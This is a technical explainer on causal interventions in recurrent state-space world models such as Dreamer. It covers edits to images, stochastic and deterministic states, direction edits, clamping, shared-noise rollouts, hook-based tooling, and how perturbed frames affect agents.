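# Intervention techniques for recurrent state-space world models such as Dreamer

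## How a Dreamer agent turns images into actions

Dreamer is a family of reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn from reward how to act in environments such as video games and robot simulations. Each agent contains a world model, a neural network that predicts how the environment will respond to actions. The world model compresses images into an internal state, and a separate network, the actor, picks an action from that state. Researchers intervene on the agent by editing the state, or the image it comes from, and observing how the model's predictions or the actor's choice change. The order of the agent's computations determines which parts of the agent an edit can affect.

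The first three versions of Dreamer use a type of world model called the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues introduced in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018) for an earlier agent called PlaNet. Its state has a deterministic part, h, and a stochastic part, z. The deterministic state is a long vector that serves as recurrent memory, and the network updates it at every step by a fixed rule. The stochastic state encodes the present moment, and the network samples it from a distribution that it recomputes at every step. PlaNet uses both because a purely deterministic model can represent only one future, and a purely random one has trouble retaining information for more than a few steps. Memory matters even in simple tasks, such as one of PlaNet's in which the camera stays still and a cart can roll out of view.

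### A step with a real image

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, give the equations for DreamerV3, the third version. Write x_t for the observation at step t, usually an image, and a_t for the action. An agent acting in its environment makes three computations, in this order:

```
h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})      update the memory
z_t ~ q(z_t | h_t, x_t)                 encode the image
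a_t ~ π(a_t | h_t, z_t)                 choose an action
```

The function f is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a recurrent network that learns how much of its old memory to keep. The distribution q is the posterior, the model's estimate of z given the memory and the current image. In DreamerV3, z consists of several categorical variables. For each variable, the encoder outputs logits (unnormalized scores), converts them to probabilities, and samples one class. The actor π takes h_t and z_t as input and outputs a distribution over actions, from which the agent samples.

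h_t is computed before x_t is used, so the current image cannot change h_t. It can change z_t, the action that depends on z_t, and the memory from h_{t+1} onward. PlaNet was designed to pass all information about the observations through the encoder's sampling step so that the network could not learn a deterministic shortcut from the input image to its reconstruction.

If someone erases the ball from a single frame of Pong, the encoder produces a z_t for a screen without a ball, but h_t still comes from the earlier frames and may well carry the ball's position and direction. The actor receives both z_t and h_t, so if it keeps tracking the ball, that does not show that it ignores information about the ball.

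*RolloutFaith* (2026), an audit of edits to the internals of visual world models, found the same division of roles experimentally. The edit changed the logits of z in DreamerV3 and left h_t unchanged at that step. Restoring the original z later left most of the edit's later effect in place, while restoring the original h removed it. So the edit entered through z, and h then carried it forward. This is evidence about the model's later states, not about what an actor does with them.

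The posterior takes the memory state h_t as an input, so changing h_t can alter how the encoder codes an unchanged image. The GRU receives the sampled z, not the probabilities it was drawn from, so an edit that shifts those probabilities without changing the sample does not affect later memory.

### A step without an image

The world model can also run with no observations at all. Only the middle line changes:

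```
h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})
z_t ~ p(z_t | h_t)
a_t ~ π(a_t | h_t, z_t)
```

Here p is the prior, the model's prediction of z from memory alone. Repeating these three lines produces an imagined rollout, a sequence of states that depends only on the starting state, the actions and the random draws. When the agent runs in the environment, information from each new image can override an edit to the state, but an imagined rollout has no new images to correct it.

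The random draws matter because a single rollout is only one sample, and two rollouts can differ without any edit. To compare DreamerV3's imagined states with the states it infers from real images, *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) copied one posterior state 500 times, replayed the recorded actions in every copy, and sampled z independently from the prior at each step. It then used the average over the 500 copies for the comparison.

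For any of this to work, codes drawn from the prior must resemble codes drawn from the posterior. DreamerV3 trains for this with two loss terms:

```
L_dyn = max(1, KL[ sg(q(z_t | h_t, x_t)) || p(z_t | h_t) ])
L_rep = max(1, KL[ q(z_t | h_t, x_t) || sg(p(z_t | h_t)) ])
```

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and equals zero when they are identical. The operator sg stops the gradient, so training treats its argument as a constant. The dynamics loss, L_dyn, therefore moves the prior toward the posterior, and L_rep moves the posterior toward the prior. DreamerV3 gives L_dyn a weight of 1 and L_rep a weight of 0.1. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) introduced unequal weighting with DreamerV2, in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, to avoid pulling good representations toward a prior that had not yet learned much.

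The "max(1, …)" switches each term off once the divergence falls below 1 nat, about 1.44 bits. Without it, the model could learn codes that are trivial to predict because they contain almost nothing about the image. It also means that training never forces the prior and posterior to coincide. They end up close enough that an actor trained mostly on the prior's codes can work with the posterior's. But some edits create states that neither distribution would produce, and training does not prepare the actor for those.

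### What else reads the state

Three more networks take (h_t, z_t) as input. The decoder reconstructs the image, the reward head predicts the reward, and the continue head predicts whether the episode goes on. Their prediction errors and the two KL terms train the whole world model.

Of these signals, the image matters most. The DreamerV2 paper reports tests on 55 Atari games in which one signal at a time was blocked from shaping the state. Blocking the image gradients lowered the score on 51 games and raised it on 3. Blocking the reward gradients made little difference overall, with 22 games worse, 15 better and 18 tied. A Dreamer state is therefore mainly a summary of what the screen looks like, including many details irrelevant to the task. It can also omit relevant ones. DreamerV2 did badly at Video Pinball, and the paper suggests that the reconstruction loss may have been too weak a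 signal for the model to learn to encode the ball, which occupies a single pixel. If that is right, no edit to that agent's state could isolate the ball.

The decoder is convenient for anyone editing states, because it turns an edited state back into a picture. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced Dreamer, says that in the reconstruction-based world model the decoder, which it calls the observation model, serves only to provide a learning signal. The actor never receives the decoder's output. The two are separate networks that take the same vector as input, and each may be sensitive to parts of it that don't affect the other.

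### How the actor learns, and what it does afterwards

The actor learns from imagined rollouts. The agent takes stored experience, infers the corresponding states, and starts 15-step rollouts from them, in which the actor chooses the actions. Over a full Atari run, DreamerV2 learned its policy from 468 billion imagined states, compared with 50 million inputs from the real game.

A 15-step rollout says nothing directly about reward on step 16. A further network, the critic, covers the gap by estimating from (h, z) how much reward will follow. Dreamer combines the critic's estimates with the predicted rewards in a quantity called the λ-return:

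```
R_t = r_t + γ c_t [ (1 - λ) v_{t+1} + λ R_{t+1} ]
```

In this formula, r_t is the predicted reward, c_t the predicted continuation, v the critic's estimate and γ a discount factor, set to 0.997 in DreamerV3. At the end of the rollout, the critic's estimate replaces R. With λ = 0, the target is one reward plus the critic's estimate for the next state, while with λ = 1 it is the sum of every imagined reward plus the critic's estimate at the end of the rollout. Dreamer uses λ = 0.95, which for the first state of a 15-step rollout puts nearly half of the weight on the full-length sum and spreads the rest over shorter ones.

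The critic learns to predict these returns, and the actor learns to increase them. In DreamerV3, the update makes an action more probable when its return exceeds the critic's estimate and less probable when it falls short, with a small bonus for keeping the choice of actions varied. The first Dreamer instead passed gradients back through the imagined states. *R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026), whose agent keeps DreamerV3's actor and critic unchanged, states that the critic also learns from replayed real trajectories, while the actor learns only from imagined ones.

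At each step in the environment, the agent computes h_t, draws z_t, and samples an action from the actor. The DreamerV3 paper states that the agent samples actions "without lookahead planning", meaning that it does not imagine future states before acting.

| Component | Used when choosing a real action | Used when training the actor in imagination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recurrent network f | yes | yes |
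| Encoder (posterior q) | yes | for the starting state only |
| Prior p | no | yes |
| Actor | yes | yes |
| Reward and continue heads | no | yes |
| Critic | no | yes |
| Decoder | no | no |

With the networks' weights fixed, an edit changes the next real action only if it changes h_t, z_t or the actor itself. Changing the predicted rewards, the critic's estimate or an entire imagined future leaves that action the same, which limits what a rollout with a clamped latent can reveal about behavior. If an edit does change an action, the environment can reach a different state and return different images, and from then on the edited and unedited runs differ partly for reasons outside the model.

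Unlike Dreamer, PlaNet and TD-MPC2 plan before each action. PlaNet has no policy network. At every step, it tries many action sequences in its RSSM, narrows the search to the best ones, and executes only the first action of the resulting sequence. TD-MPC2 (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) also searches over latent rollouts at each step, using a learned policy to suggest candidates. In both agents, an edit to the predicted future can therefore change the next action.

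Good play by a Dreamer agent is also weak evidence that its imagined futures are accurate. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained DreamerV3 on Pong, froze its world model, and trained a new policy from scratch entirely inside it. In the real game, where scores run from -21 to 21, the original agent averaged -5.5 and the new policy averaged -20.9. The Pong result rests on one training seed, and -5.5 is not strong play, but new policies also did worse than the originals in 23 of 26 Atari games. Lu, Xia and colleagues suggest that the world model may act as a local data augmentor, supplying variations on recent experience near the current policy while new data keep correcting it. Their test partly supported this idea. DreamerV3 got worse when they froze the model partway through training and let the policy continue, but some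 other agents did not. A rollout from an edited state therefore shows what the model predicts, which may differ from what would happen in the game.

### Differences between versions that matter for editing

In the first Dreamer, z is a 30-dimensional vector sampled from a Gaussian, so an experimenter can shift it slightly in any direction and still have a value that the model could have sampled.

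DreamerV2 replaced the Gaussian with 32 categorical variables of 32 classes each. A sample is 32 concatenated one-hot vectors, so it has 1,024 entries, of which exactly 32 are ones and the rest are zeros. Adding a fraction to one entry gives a vector that sampling could never produce. To avoid this, an edit must either swap one class for another or change the logits and resample.

DreamerV3 keeps the categorical form but varies the number of classes with model size, from 16 in the smallest model to 96 in the largest. It also mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into the probabilities. If this mixing happens after an edit to the logits, each of 64 classes keeps a probability of at least about 0.00016, however large the edit. The actor's output has the same 1% mixture, so an occasional odd action can be due to chance.

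Other variants remove the decoder. R2-Dreamer passes the state (h, z) through a linear layer and trains the result to match the encoder's embedding of the current image, feature by feature, while discouraging features from duplicating one another. Morihira and colleagues object to reconstruction because large, irrelevant backgrounds dominate the pixel loss at the expense of small objects that matter. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) describes NE-Dreamer, which trains its state to predict the embedding of the next image. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues ran both agents alongside DreamerV3 in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026). All three agents have the same recurrent dynamics and the same kind of actor and critic, and differ mainly in how training ties the state to observations. The equations above still apply, and edits can be made in the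 same places. Without a decoder, however, the experimenter has no image to show whether an edit meant to move an object has moved it. A reward prediction or a separately trained readout can serve as a check, though neither covers the whole scene.

Some Dreamer-style agents replace the GRU with another kind of memory. TWISTER uses a transformer, and R2I uses a structured state-space model. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares both with DreamerV3.

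*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which replaces the RSSM with a tokenizer that compresses video frames into continuous representations and a transformer that predicts the next representations from earlier ones and the actions. In the Minecraft version, the memory is the transformer's attention over the last 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds. An experimenter therefore has no single vector h to copy or overwrite, and if they alter one stored frame, the model can still use the others. The tokenizer has a decoder, so the experimenter can still view generated frames.

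The policy in Dreamer 4 uses "agent tokens" inside the transformer. These can attend to all other tokens, but no other tokens can attend to them. Editing just the agent tokens could therefore change the chosen action while affecting the predicted frames only through that action. An RSSM has no equivalent place to intervene, because the actor's input is the same vector from which the model computes its next state.

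## Five kinds of edit and what each leaves to be recomputed

An intervention on a Dreamer agent replaces the value of one variable in the chain from image to action. The model then recomputes whatever depends on that variable and leaves everything upstream unchanged. The effect of a change such as "there is now an obstacle on the left" therefore depends on where the experimenter makes it. A change to the image passes through the encoder, which also takes the old memory as input, while a change to the memory reaches the actor directly.

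### Replacing a variable

Causal analysis has a notation for this. The expression do(z_t = v) means deleting the equation that normally determines z_t and putting the constant v in its place:

```
h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})      keeps its value
z_t = v                                 replaces z_t ~ q(z_t | h_t, x_t)
a_t ~ π(a_t | h_t, z_t)                 recomputed
```

The edit cannot change h_t, which lies upstream of z_t. It can change the action a_t and the next memory h_{t+1}, which lie downstream.

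Setting a variable to a value is different from observing that it has that value. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, demonstrated this with two agents in a T-shaped maze. A reward pill lay at one end of the crossbar, and the floor was either sand or grass. Agent A trained only on mazes where the pill was on the left if the floor was sand and on the right if it was grass. Agent B trained on all four combinations of floor and pill position. In mazes with the usual pairing, both agents turned left an estimated 99.6% of the time when the pill was on the left. When the researchers placed the pill on the left regardless of the floor, agent B still turned left 99.6% of the time, but agent A did so only 53.6% of the time because it had been following the floor.

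Dreamer's h and z are correlated because both summarize the same recent screens. If an agent swerves whenever z encodes an obstacle, the cause may instead be information about the obstacle in h. To find out which one causes the swerve, an experimenter has to set one and leave the other unchanged.

Déletang and colleagues edited only the environment and the agents' behavior, but they note that one could also intervene directly on an agent's internal state. Their simulator treats a run as a deterministic process plus a random seed. Changing the state at step 2 and rerunning the process produces a branch that shares step 1 with the original run.

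### The five edits

The expression do(z_t = v) leaves several choices open. The experimenter must choose which variable to edit (the site), whether to edit it before or after the model samples z at that step, how many steps the edit lasts, where the new value comes from, and what to hold fixed.

| Edit | Site | Timing | Duration | Source of the new value | Held fixed at that step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
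| Change the image and re-encode it | x_t | before sampling z_t | one frame or many | a retouched or substituted image | h_t |
| Set the stochastic state | z_t or its logits | logits before sampling, z_t after | usually one step | a chosen class, or a donor state copied from another run | h_t and x_t |
| Set the deterministic state | h_t | before sampling to recompute z_t, after to keep it | usually one step | usually a donor state | x_t, and z_t if the edit comes after sampling |
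| Add a direction | h_t, z_t or the logits | before or after sampling | one step or several | the current value plus a multiple of a fixed vector | the rest of the state |
| Clamp | any part of the state, here z_t | after the model computes it | every step | one value, imposed again each time | the clamped part |

With any of the five kinds of edit, the experimenter can also replay the recorded actions and reuse the same random draws in the edited and unedited runs. Replaying the actions prevents the edit from affecting the run through changed actions. Reusing the draws, which this report calls shared noise, removes differences due to chance.

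*VIGOR* (2026) notes that DreamerV3 encodes only the current image, while the TD-MPC2 agent in its comparison receives the last three frames as a stack. An edited frame would therefore stay in the TD-MPC2 agent's input for three steps. In DreamerV3 it is in the input for one step, and its influence can last only through the recurrent state.

For z, the choice between editing the logits and editing the sample matters. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested which parts of a DreamerV3 state let a simple readout recover the current value of a task variable. The posterior logits, after centering, passed at all four training checkpoints. The sampled code, its most likely value, h, and h joined to z passed at none, and drawing up to 1,024 samples was not enough to match the logits. An experimenter could therefore find a feature in the logits but not in the sample,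 which is what the actor and the recurrent network receive. The test covers only fixed readouts of the current state, so the actor could still extract the same information from (h, z) in some other way.

A direction edit shifts the current value instead of overwriting it. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, did this in a small recurrent model of two colliding objects, which is not a Dreamer and has no actor. They added a vector, built from four learned directions, once to the model's 192-dimensional memory, then ran the model for 12 steps without observations or further correction. Reapplying the change at every step would have prevented them from telling whether the model's own dynamics would carry it forward.

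*RolloutFaith* gives a fully specified example of an edit to DreamerV3's prior logits, an array of 32 variables with 16 classes each. After 64 real frames and four unedited predictions, the researchers replaced these logits once with the ones the posterior computes from the real image for that step. They did this before the model mixed in its 1% of uniform probability and sampled z. They kept h_t, the later actions and the random draws fixed, then let the model predict eight more steps.

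### A toy agent

How these choices affect an action is easiest to see in an agent small enough to work out by hand. Let x, h and z each be a single number that measures one feature, such as an obstacle on the left, where 0 means absent and 1 means present. The agent can go left or right.

```
memory                 h_t = 0.8 h_{t-1} + 0.2 z_{t-1}
code, real image       z_t = 0.5 h_t + 0.5 x_t        (posterior)
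code, imagination      z_t = h_t                      (prior)
log-odds of "right"    L_t = 2 h_t + z_t
probability            P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^{-L_t})
```

The toy model uses the mean of each distribution instead of a sample, and its memory update does not take the action as input. Using means is harmless here because the updates are linear. In a real Dreamer, the average of many sampled rollouts can differ from a single rollout that uses means. For DreamerV3, *Understanding the limits of latent world models* plots the average of 500 rollouts separately from a deterministic rollout.

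Everything starts at 0, so P(right) = 0.50. Suppose the experimenter wants the feature to be 1.

**One edited frame.** Setting x_t = 1 leaves h_t at 0, because the model has already computed it. The encoder averages the new image with h_t and outputs z_t = 0.5. The log-odds are 0.5, and P(right) rises to 0.62.

**Setting z.** Setting z_t = 1 bypasses the encoder, so the old memory no longer dilutes the change. P(right) is 0.73.

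**Setting h.** The effect of setting h_t = 1 depends on whether the experimenter does it before or after the model computes z_t. If they set it afterward, z_t stays at 0, the log-odds are 2, and P(right) is 0.88. If they set it beforehand, the encoder combines the new memory with the unchanged image and outputs z_t = 0.5, and P(right) is 0.92.

**Rewriting the history.** Editing the current frame and the ten before it raises P(right) to 0.89, and also editing the ten before those raises it to 0.94. As more of the history is edited, h and z both approach 1 and P(right) approaches 0.95. A single edited frame therefore produces only a small part of the response the agent would have to an obstacle that had been there all along.

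**Adding a direction.** The state settles at (h, z) = (1, 1) when the feature is always present and at (0, 0) when it is always absent. The direction is the difference between them, (1, 1). Adding all of it to the starting state gives 0.95, the same as rewriting the whole history, and adding half of it gives 0.82. If the feature was already present, adding the direction moves the state to (2, 2), which no sequence of frames between 0 and 1 could produce. Setting h and z to 1 would have left the state at (1, 1).

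**Clamping z.** Holding z at 1 throughout an imagined rollout moves the memory from 0 to 0.2, 0.36 and 0.488, approaching 1. P(right) rises from 0.73 to 0.80, 0.85 and 0.88, approaching 0.95. The initial 0.73 is the same as for the one-shot edit, and the rest of the rise comes from the memory.

Clamping z gives the same sequence when real frames keep arriving. Images reach the toy's memory only through z, as they do in an RSSM, so holding all of z fixed prevents the agent from receiving any information from the screen. In DreamerV3, an experimenter can avoid this by clamping one categorical variable and leaving the others free.

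The order of these results depends on the actor's weights, which are arbitrary. With log-odds of h + 2z, setting z would give 0.88, and setting h after z would give 0.73. Only the list of variables that each edit leaves to be recomputed carries over to a real agent.

### Effects now and effects later

Each one-shot edit also affects later steps. The next table gives P(right) at the edited step and one step later, both when a real frame with x = 0 arrives and when the agent imagines.

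| One-shot edit | (h, z) after the edit | P(right) now | Next step, real frame | Next step, imagined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One frame edited | (0, 0.5) | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| z set to 1 | (0, 1) | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| h set to 1, z left alone | (1, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| h set to 1, z recomputed | (1, 0.5) | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Direction (1, 1) added | (1, 1) | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

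When the experimenter sets h and leaves z alone, the imagined effect grows after the edit ends. At the edited step, z still has its old value of 0. One step later, the model computes a new z from the edited memory, which also favors going right.

The longer-run behavior follows from substituting the equation for z into the one for h:

```
real images:    h_{t+1} = 0.9 h_t + 0.1 x_t
imagination:    h_{t+1} = h_t
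```

After the one-shot edit to z, the memory at the next step is 0.2. In imagination it stays there for good, and P(right) stays at 0.65. When frames with x = 0 keep arriving, the memory shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step, from 0.2 to 0.18 to 0.162, and the effect on the memory halves about every six and a half steps. (These equations describe an unclamped agent. A clamp replaces the equation for z, so the substitution no longer applies.)

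The toy retains edits perfectly in imagination because its prior copies the memory. A trained network may forget an edit, amplify it or turn it into something else. An appendix to *RolloutFaith* gives a sufficient condition for forgetting. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the current one. If the largest stretching factor of J stays below a fixed number less than 1 at every step, then to first order the influence of a small edit decays geometrically. Where J expands or rotates the change, the effect can persist, grow or reverse. The derivation assumes a smooth transition, so it doesn't cover the jumps when a categorical sample switches class.

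An edit can also affect only the current step or only the next one. Adding 1 to the toy's h and subtracting 2 from its z leaves the log-odds at 0, so P(right) stays at 0.50. At the next step the memory is 0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4, and with a blank real frame P(right) is 0.73. Subtracting 4 from z instead of 2 lowers P(right) to 0.12 at once, but the memory at the next step is 0.8 - 0.8 = 0, so the effect is gone. Someone who looked only at the current action would miss the first edit's effect and overestimate the second's.

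To measure the two effects separately, *RolloutFaith* scores an edit at the edited step and then averages its scores over the next eight steps. In DreamerV3, inserting the posterior's logits improved predictions on Crafter, a survival game, by 2.71 percentage points at the edited step and 1.24 points afterwards. But on Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, the gain rose from 0.52 points to 0.92. These scores measure how well the predicted images match the real ones under fixed actions, so they don't show which actions the actor would have chosen.

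An experimenter can separate the effects on the actor more directly by editing only one copy of (h, z), either the one passed to the actor or the one passed to the recurrent network. In the toy example, setting z = 1 only in the actor's copy gives 0.73 now and 0.50 at the next step. Setting it only in the recurrent network's copy gives 0.50 now and, with a blank frame, 0.62 at the next step.

In a live environment, an edit that changes the agent's action can also affect later steps by changing the images the agent receives. Replaying the recorded actions prevents this, and the experimenter can still read the actor's probabilities at each step without executing its choices. This measures how the edit changes what the agent would do in states along the original path. The experimenter has to let the edited agent act to learn where it would end up.

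Some work on counterfactuals in world models does the reverse, keeping the starting state fixed and changing the actions. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026), for example, starts from one history and rolls the model forward under many candidate action sequences. This shows what the model predicts would follow from each sequence, but not which part of the state made the actor prefer one of them.

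### Shared noise

Using the same random noise in the edited and unedited runs removes action differences that the edit didn't cause. Suppose the toy agent draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and goes right if u is below P(right), which is 0.50 without an edit and 0.62 with one edited frame. If both runs use the same u, their actions differ only when u falls between 0.50 and 0.62, about 12% of the time, and the edit causes each of those differences. If each run draws its own u, the actions differ half the time, as they would between two unedited runs.

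Ma, Shi and Xu (2026), in *Twin Rollouts*, develop this idea for video world models and call the result "noise-coupled twin rollouts". They write each step of a model as

```
x_{k+1} = G(x_{≤k}, a_k, ε_k)
```

where x is here the model's generated output and ε_k is all the randomness that step k uses. Once the starting point, the actions and the ε's are fixed, the whole rollout is fixed. To make a twin, the experimenter keeps the rollout up to step t*, changes either the state at t* or the actions from then on, and reuses the stored ε's. For a model that samples discrete codes, as DreamerV3 does, ε can consist of uniform numbers like u above.

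Each noise draw has to stay matched to its time step. Ma and colleagues index the noise by absolute time, so the twin uses the draw for step t at step t no matter how many samples it has generated. In a Dreamer experiment, starting both runs from the same seed may not be enough to ensure this. If the edited run encodes an image twice and draws one extra z, every later draw from that random-number generator shifts by one place, and the runs no longer use the same noise at the same step.

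Judea Pearl's procedure for counterfactuals begins with abduction, which infers the background circumstances behind what actually happened. Abduction is exact for a rollout the model generated, because the experimenter has stored those circumstances. For a recorded real-world episode, they have to be inferred. *Look Back* (2026) does this by running a world model backwards to recover the noise. According to the paper, independent branches differ in both action and luck, while branches that reuse the recovered noise differ only in action. Its guarantee applies to models that are invertible in their noise. DreamerV3's categorical sampling is not invertible, because many values of the noise u lead to the same class.

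*Twin Rollouts* has so far illustrated its framework only with a trained model of a small deterministic grid world. When the two branches shared noise, the regions that the change could not have affected stayed almost identical. With separate noise, those regions filled with sampling differences. *RolloutFaith* used shared noise in DreamerV3 and included a check that the draws matched. When the researchers restored both h and z to their unedited values one step after the edit, the rest of the rollout matched the unedited one exactly, which would have been very unlikely with mismatched draws.

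Averaging over many independent runs instead estimates the mean effect, but not the effect on any particular run. It is also less precise than sharing random draws for the same number of runs. With 500 edited and 500 unedited toy runs, the 12-point difference in how often the agent goes right has a standard error of about 3.1 points with independent draws and 1.5 with shared ones. An experimenter can avoid sampling the current action by comparing the actor's two probabilities, but z is still random.

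### Hooks, caches and replay

Researchers make most of these edits with hooks. A hook is a function that runs whenever the network reaches a named point in its computation, and it can read or overwrite the value there. A cache stores the values from a run so that researchers can inspect them or copy them into another run. Hooks and caches are both standard in language model research. *The Hook System* describes how one call in the TransformerLens library runs the model and returns its output along with every cached value, indexed by name.

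*One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) presents WorldModelLens, an open-source library that supports actions and imagined rollouts, which language-model tools do not. Each supported model needs an adapter with four methods. `initial_state` creates the starting memory, `encode` turns an observation into a distribution over z, `sample_z` samples z from that distribution, and `transition` updates the memory. The decoder, the reward and continue heads, the actor and the critic are optional.

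A hook in WorldModelLens has a component name and a time, and it runs before or after the component at a single step or over a range of steps. The five edits fit this interface as follows:

| Edit | Where to make it |
| --- | --- |
| Change the image | the observation passed to `encode` |
| Set the logits of z | between `encode` and `sample_z` |
| Set z | after `sample_z` |
| Set h | after `transition`, or after `sample_z` to leave z alone |
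| Add a direction | any of these points in the state, with a function that adds a vector |
| Clamp | any of these points in the state, over a range of steps |

When an experimenter sets h and recomputes z, the result depends on which memory the encoder receives. The library's general formula uses the memory from the previous step, but Dreamer's posterior uses h_t, which the model has already updated. The experimenter should check which one the Dreamer adapter passes to `encode` before relying on this edit.

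Two other functions run the model over a sequence of time steps. `imagine` rolls the model forward from a chosen state without observations, sampling actions from the actor if there is one. Intervention replay reruns a recorded trajectory with hooks installed, so the experimenter can compare the model's predictions with and without the edit.

The library also includes activation patching, which copies a value from a "clean" run into a "corrupted" one and reports how much of the difference in output it restores:

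```
recovery = (patched - corrupted) / (clean - corrupted)
```

The library limits the result to between 0 and 1, so a patch that pushed the agent to the left would score 0, the same as a patch that did nothing. In the toy, the clean run is the one with the rewritten history, where P(right) is 0.95, and the corrupted run is the one with nothing present, where it is 0.50. Copying z from the clean run recovers 51% of the difference, and copying h while leaving z alone recovers 84%. The two add up to more than 100% because the probability flattens out as it nears 1. In log-odds, the shares are one third and two thirds.

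Challagundla and colleagues measured how much the library slows down I-JEPA, a self-supervised image model. Installing the hook points without using them added about 12% to the time per step, and caching everything made each step take 6.7 times as long. I-JEPA is also the only model on which they demonstrate the analyses in depth, and it has no actions, rewards or actor. The library is alpha software with adapters for PlaNet and the first three Dreamers, but the full-scale Dreamer study is still in progress. Some adapters reimplement an architecture instead of loading the published weights, so results from them apply to the reimplementation and not the original agent.

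## Editing the observation and encoding it again

An experimenter who edits the observation changes what the agent receives and leaves its internals alone. They alter a frame, pass it through the agent's normal encoder along with the memory the agent had at that step, and read the actor's output:

```
h_t  = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})     unchanged
z'_t ~ q(z_t | h_t, x'_t)               encode the edited image
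π(a_t | h_t, z'_t)                      compare with π(a_t | h_t, z_t)
```

The experimenter can make the edited image x' by retouching the original frame, for example by painting over the ball with the background color. This works on any recording, but it can leave smudges and seams that would never appear in the game. With control of the simulator, the experimenter can avoid these artifacts by moving the ball in the game's state and rendering a new frame. In both cases the encoder samples z', so the comparison requires using the same sampling noise for both images or averaging over many samples.

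### One frame, a run of frames or the whole history

The edit can cover the current frame, every frame from step s onward, or every frame since the episode began. To edit every frame, the experimenter resets the memory to its starting value and replays the recording with edited images and the original actions.

| Frames edited | Memory when the actor chooses a_t | Situation it imitates |
| --- | --- | --- |
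| x_t only | built from the original frames | an obstacle that has just appeared |
| x_s to x_t | original up to step s, then increasingly edited | an obstacle that appeared at step s |
| x_1 to x_t | built only from edited frames | an obstacle that was always there |

The toy agent responded much more weakly to one edited frame than to a rewritten history. One reason is that the encoder combines the image with what the memory predicts. A simplified calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Take a single step, ignore the 1-nat cutoff, and suppose that training minimizes the image loss plus β times the divergence of the posterior from the prior. The best posterior is then

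```
q(z | h, x) ∝ p(z | h) · p(x | h, z)^(1/β)
```

where p(x | h, z) is how well the decoder's picture fits the image. With β = 1, this is Bayes' rule. Suppose the memory gives an obstacle a 5% chance, and the edited image fits "obstacle" 1.5 times as well as "no obstacle". The posterior probability of an obstacle is then only about 7%. With β = 0.1, the weight DreamerV3 gives to L_rep, it is about 75%. DreamerV3's training therefore favors the image, and memory should outweigh an edit mainly when the edit is small or ambiguous. A trained network only approximates this formula. Even when z follows the edited image completely, the actor still receives the old h_t alongside it.

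Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, measured how much a DreamerV2 encoder relies on memory by also running it with an empty memory, h_0. Two of their divergences are useful here:

```
surprise         KL[ q(z | h, x) || p(z | h) ]         how far the image moved the prediction
use of memory    KL[ q(z | h, x) || q(z | h_0, x) ]    how far memory changed the code for the image
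```

In MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds, the encoder at first relied mostly on the image. It used memory more later in training, while surprise fell.

An experimenter can compute both quantities for an edited frame. High surprise means that the encoder detected something the memory did not predict. If surprise stays at its usual level, either the edit matches what the memory predicted or the encoder barely detected it.

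In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) added noise to images in two simulators, including the driving simulator CARLA, and found that DreamerV3's surprise grew with the noise's intensity. The standard encoder therefore doesn't simply discard a frame that clashes with its prediction. The researchers added a filter that encodes and reconstructs each frame with an empty memory. If the reconstruction error is more than five standard deviations from its normal average, the agent ignores the frame and acts on the prior's prediction instead. The same error is useful for checking an edited image, because it shows whether the image is unfamiliar regardless of the history.

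### From the image to z, and from z to later memory

An appendix to *VIGOR* traces two routes by which a perturbed image affects DreamerV3 when the agent is acting. One runs through z_t to the current action, and the other through z_t to later memory, even if every later frame is clean:

```
x'_t → z'_t → a'_t
       z'_t → h'_{t+1} → z'_{t+1} and a'_{t+1} → ...
```

These are the only two routes when the experimenter replays the recorded actions.

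An edited image can keep affecting the agent through its memory until clean frames correct it. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) perturbed the images given to four Dreamer-family agents. They used the model's gradients to search for the most harmful pattern, while keeping the change to each pixel within a small limit. One of their attacks maximizes the divergence between posterior and prior, so it searches for images that most strongly contradict what the model predicts from memory. The table gives their Dreamer agent's scores on four simulated control tasks, averaged over perturbation sizes, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

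| Frames perturbed | Images chosen to contradict memory | Random noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.585 | 0.911 |
| First half of the episode | 0.748 | 0.917 |
| Second half | 0.802 | 0.942 |
| Every second frame | 0.803 | 0.921 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.950 | 0.966 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.963 | 0.966 |

If 0.966 is taken as the undisturbed score, perturbing every frame reduced the score by 0.381, every second frame by 0.163, and every fourth frame by 0.016. Perturbing a quarter of the frames thus caused about 4% of the drop caused by perturbing all of them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clean observations partly re-anchor the state when they arrive often enough. The effect of editing a single frame may therefore fade quickly, so it is best to read the actor's output at that step and the next few.

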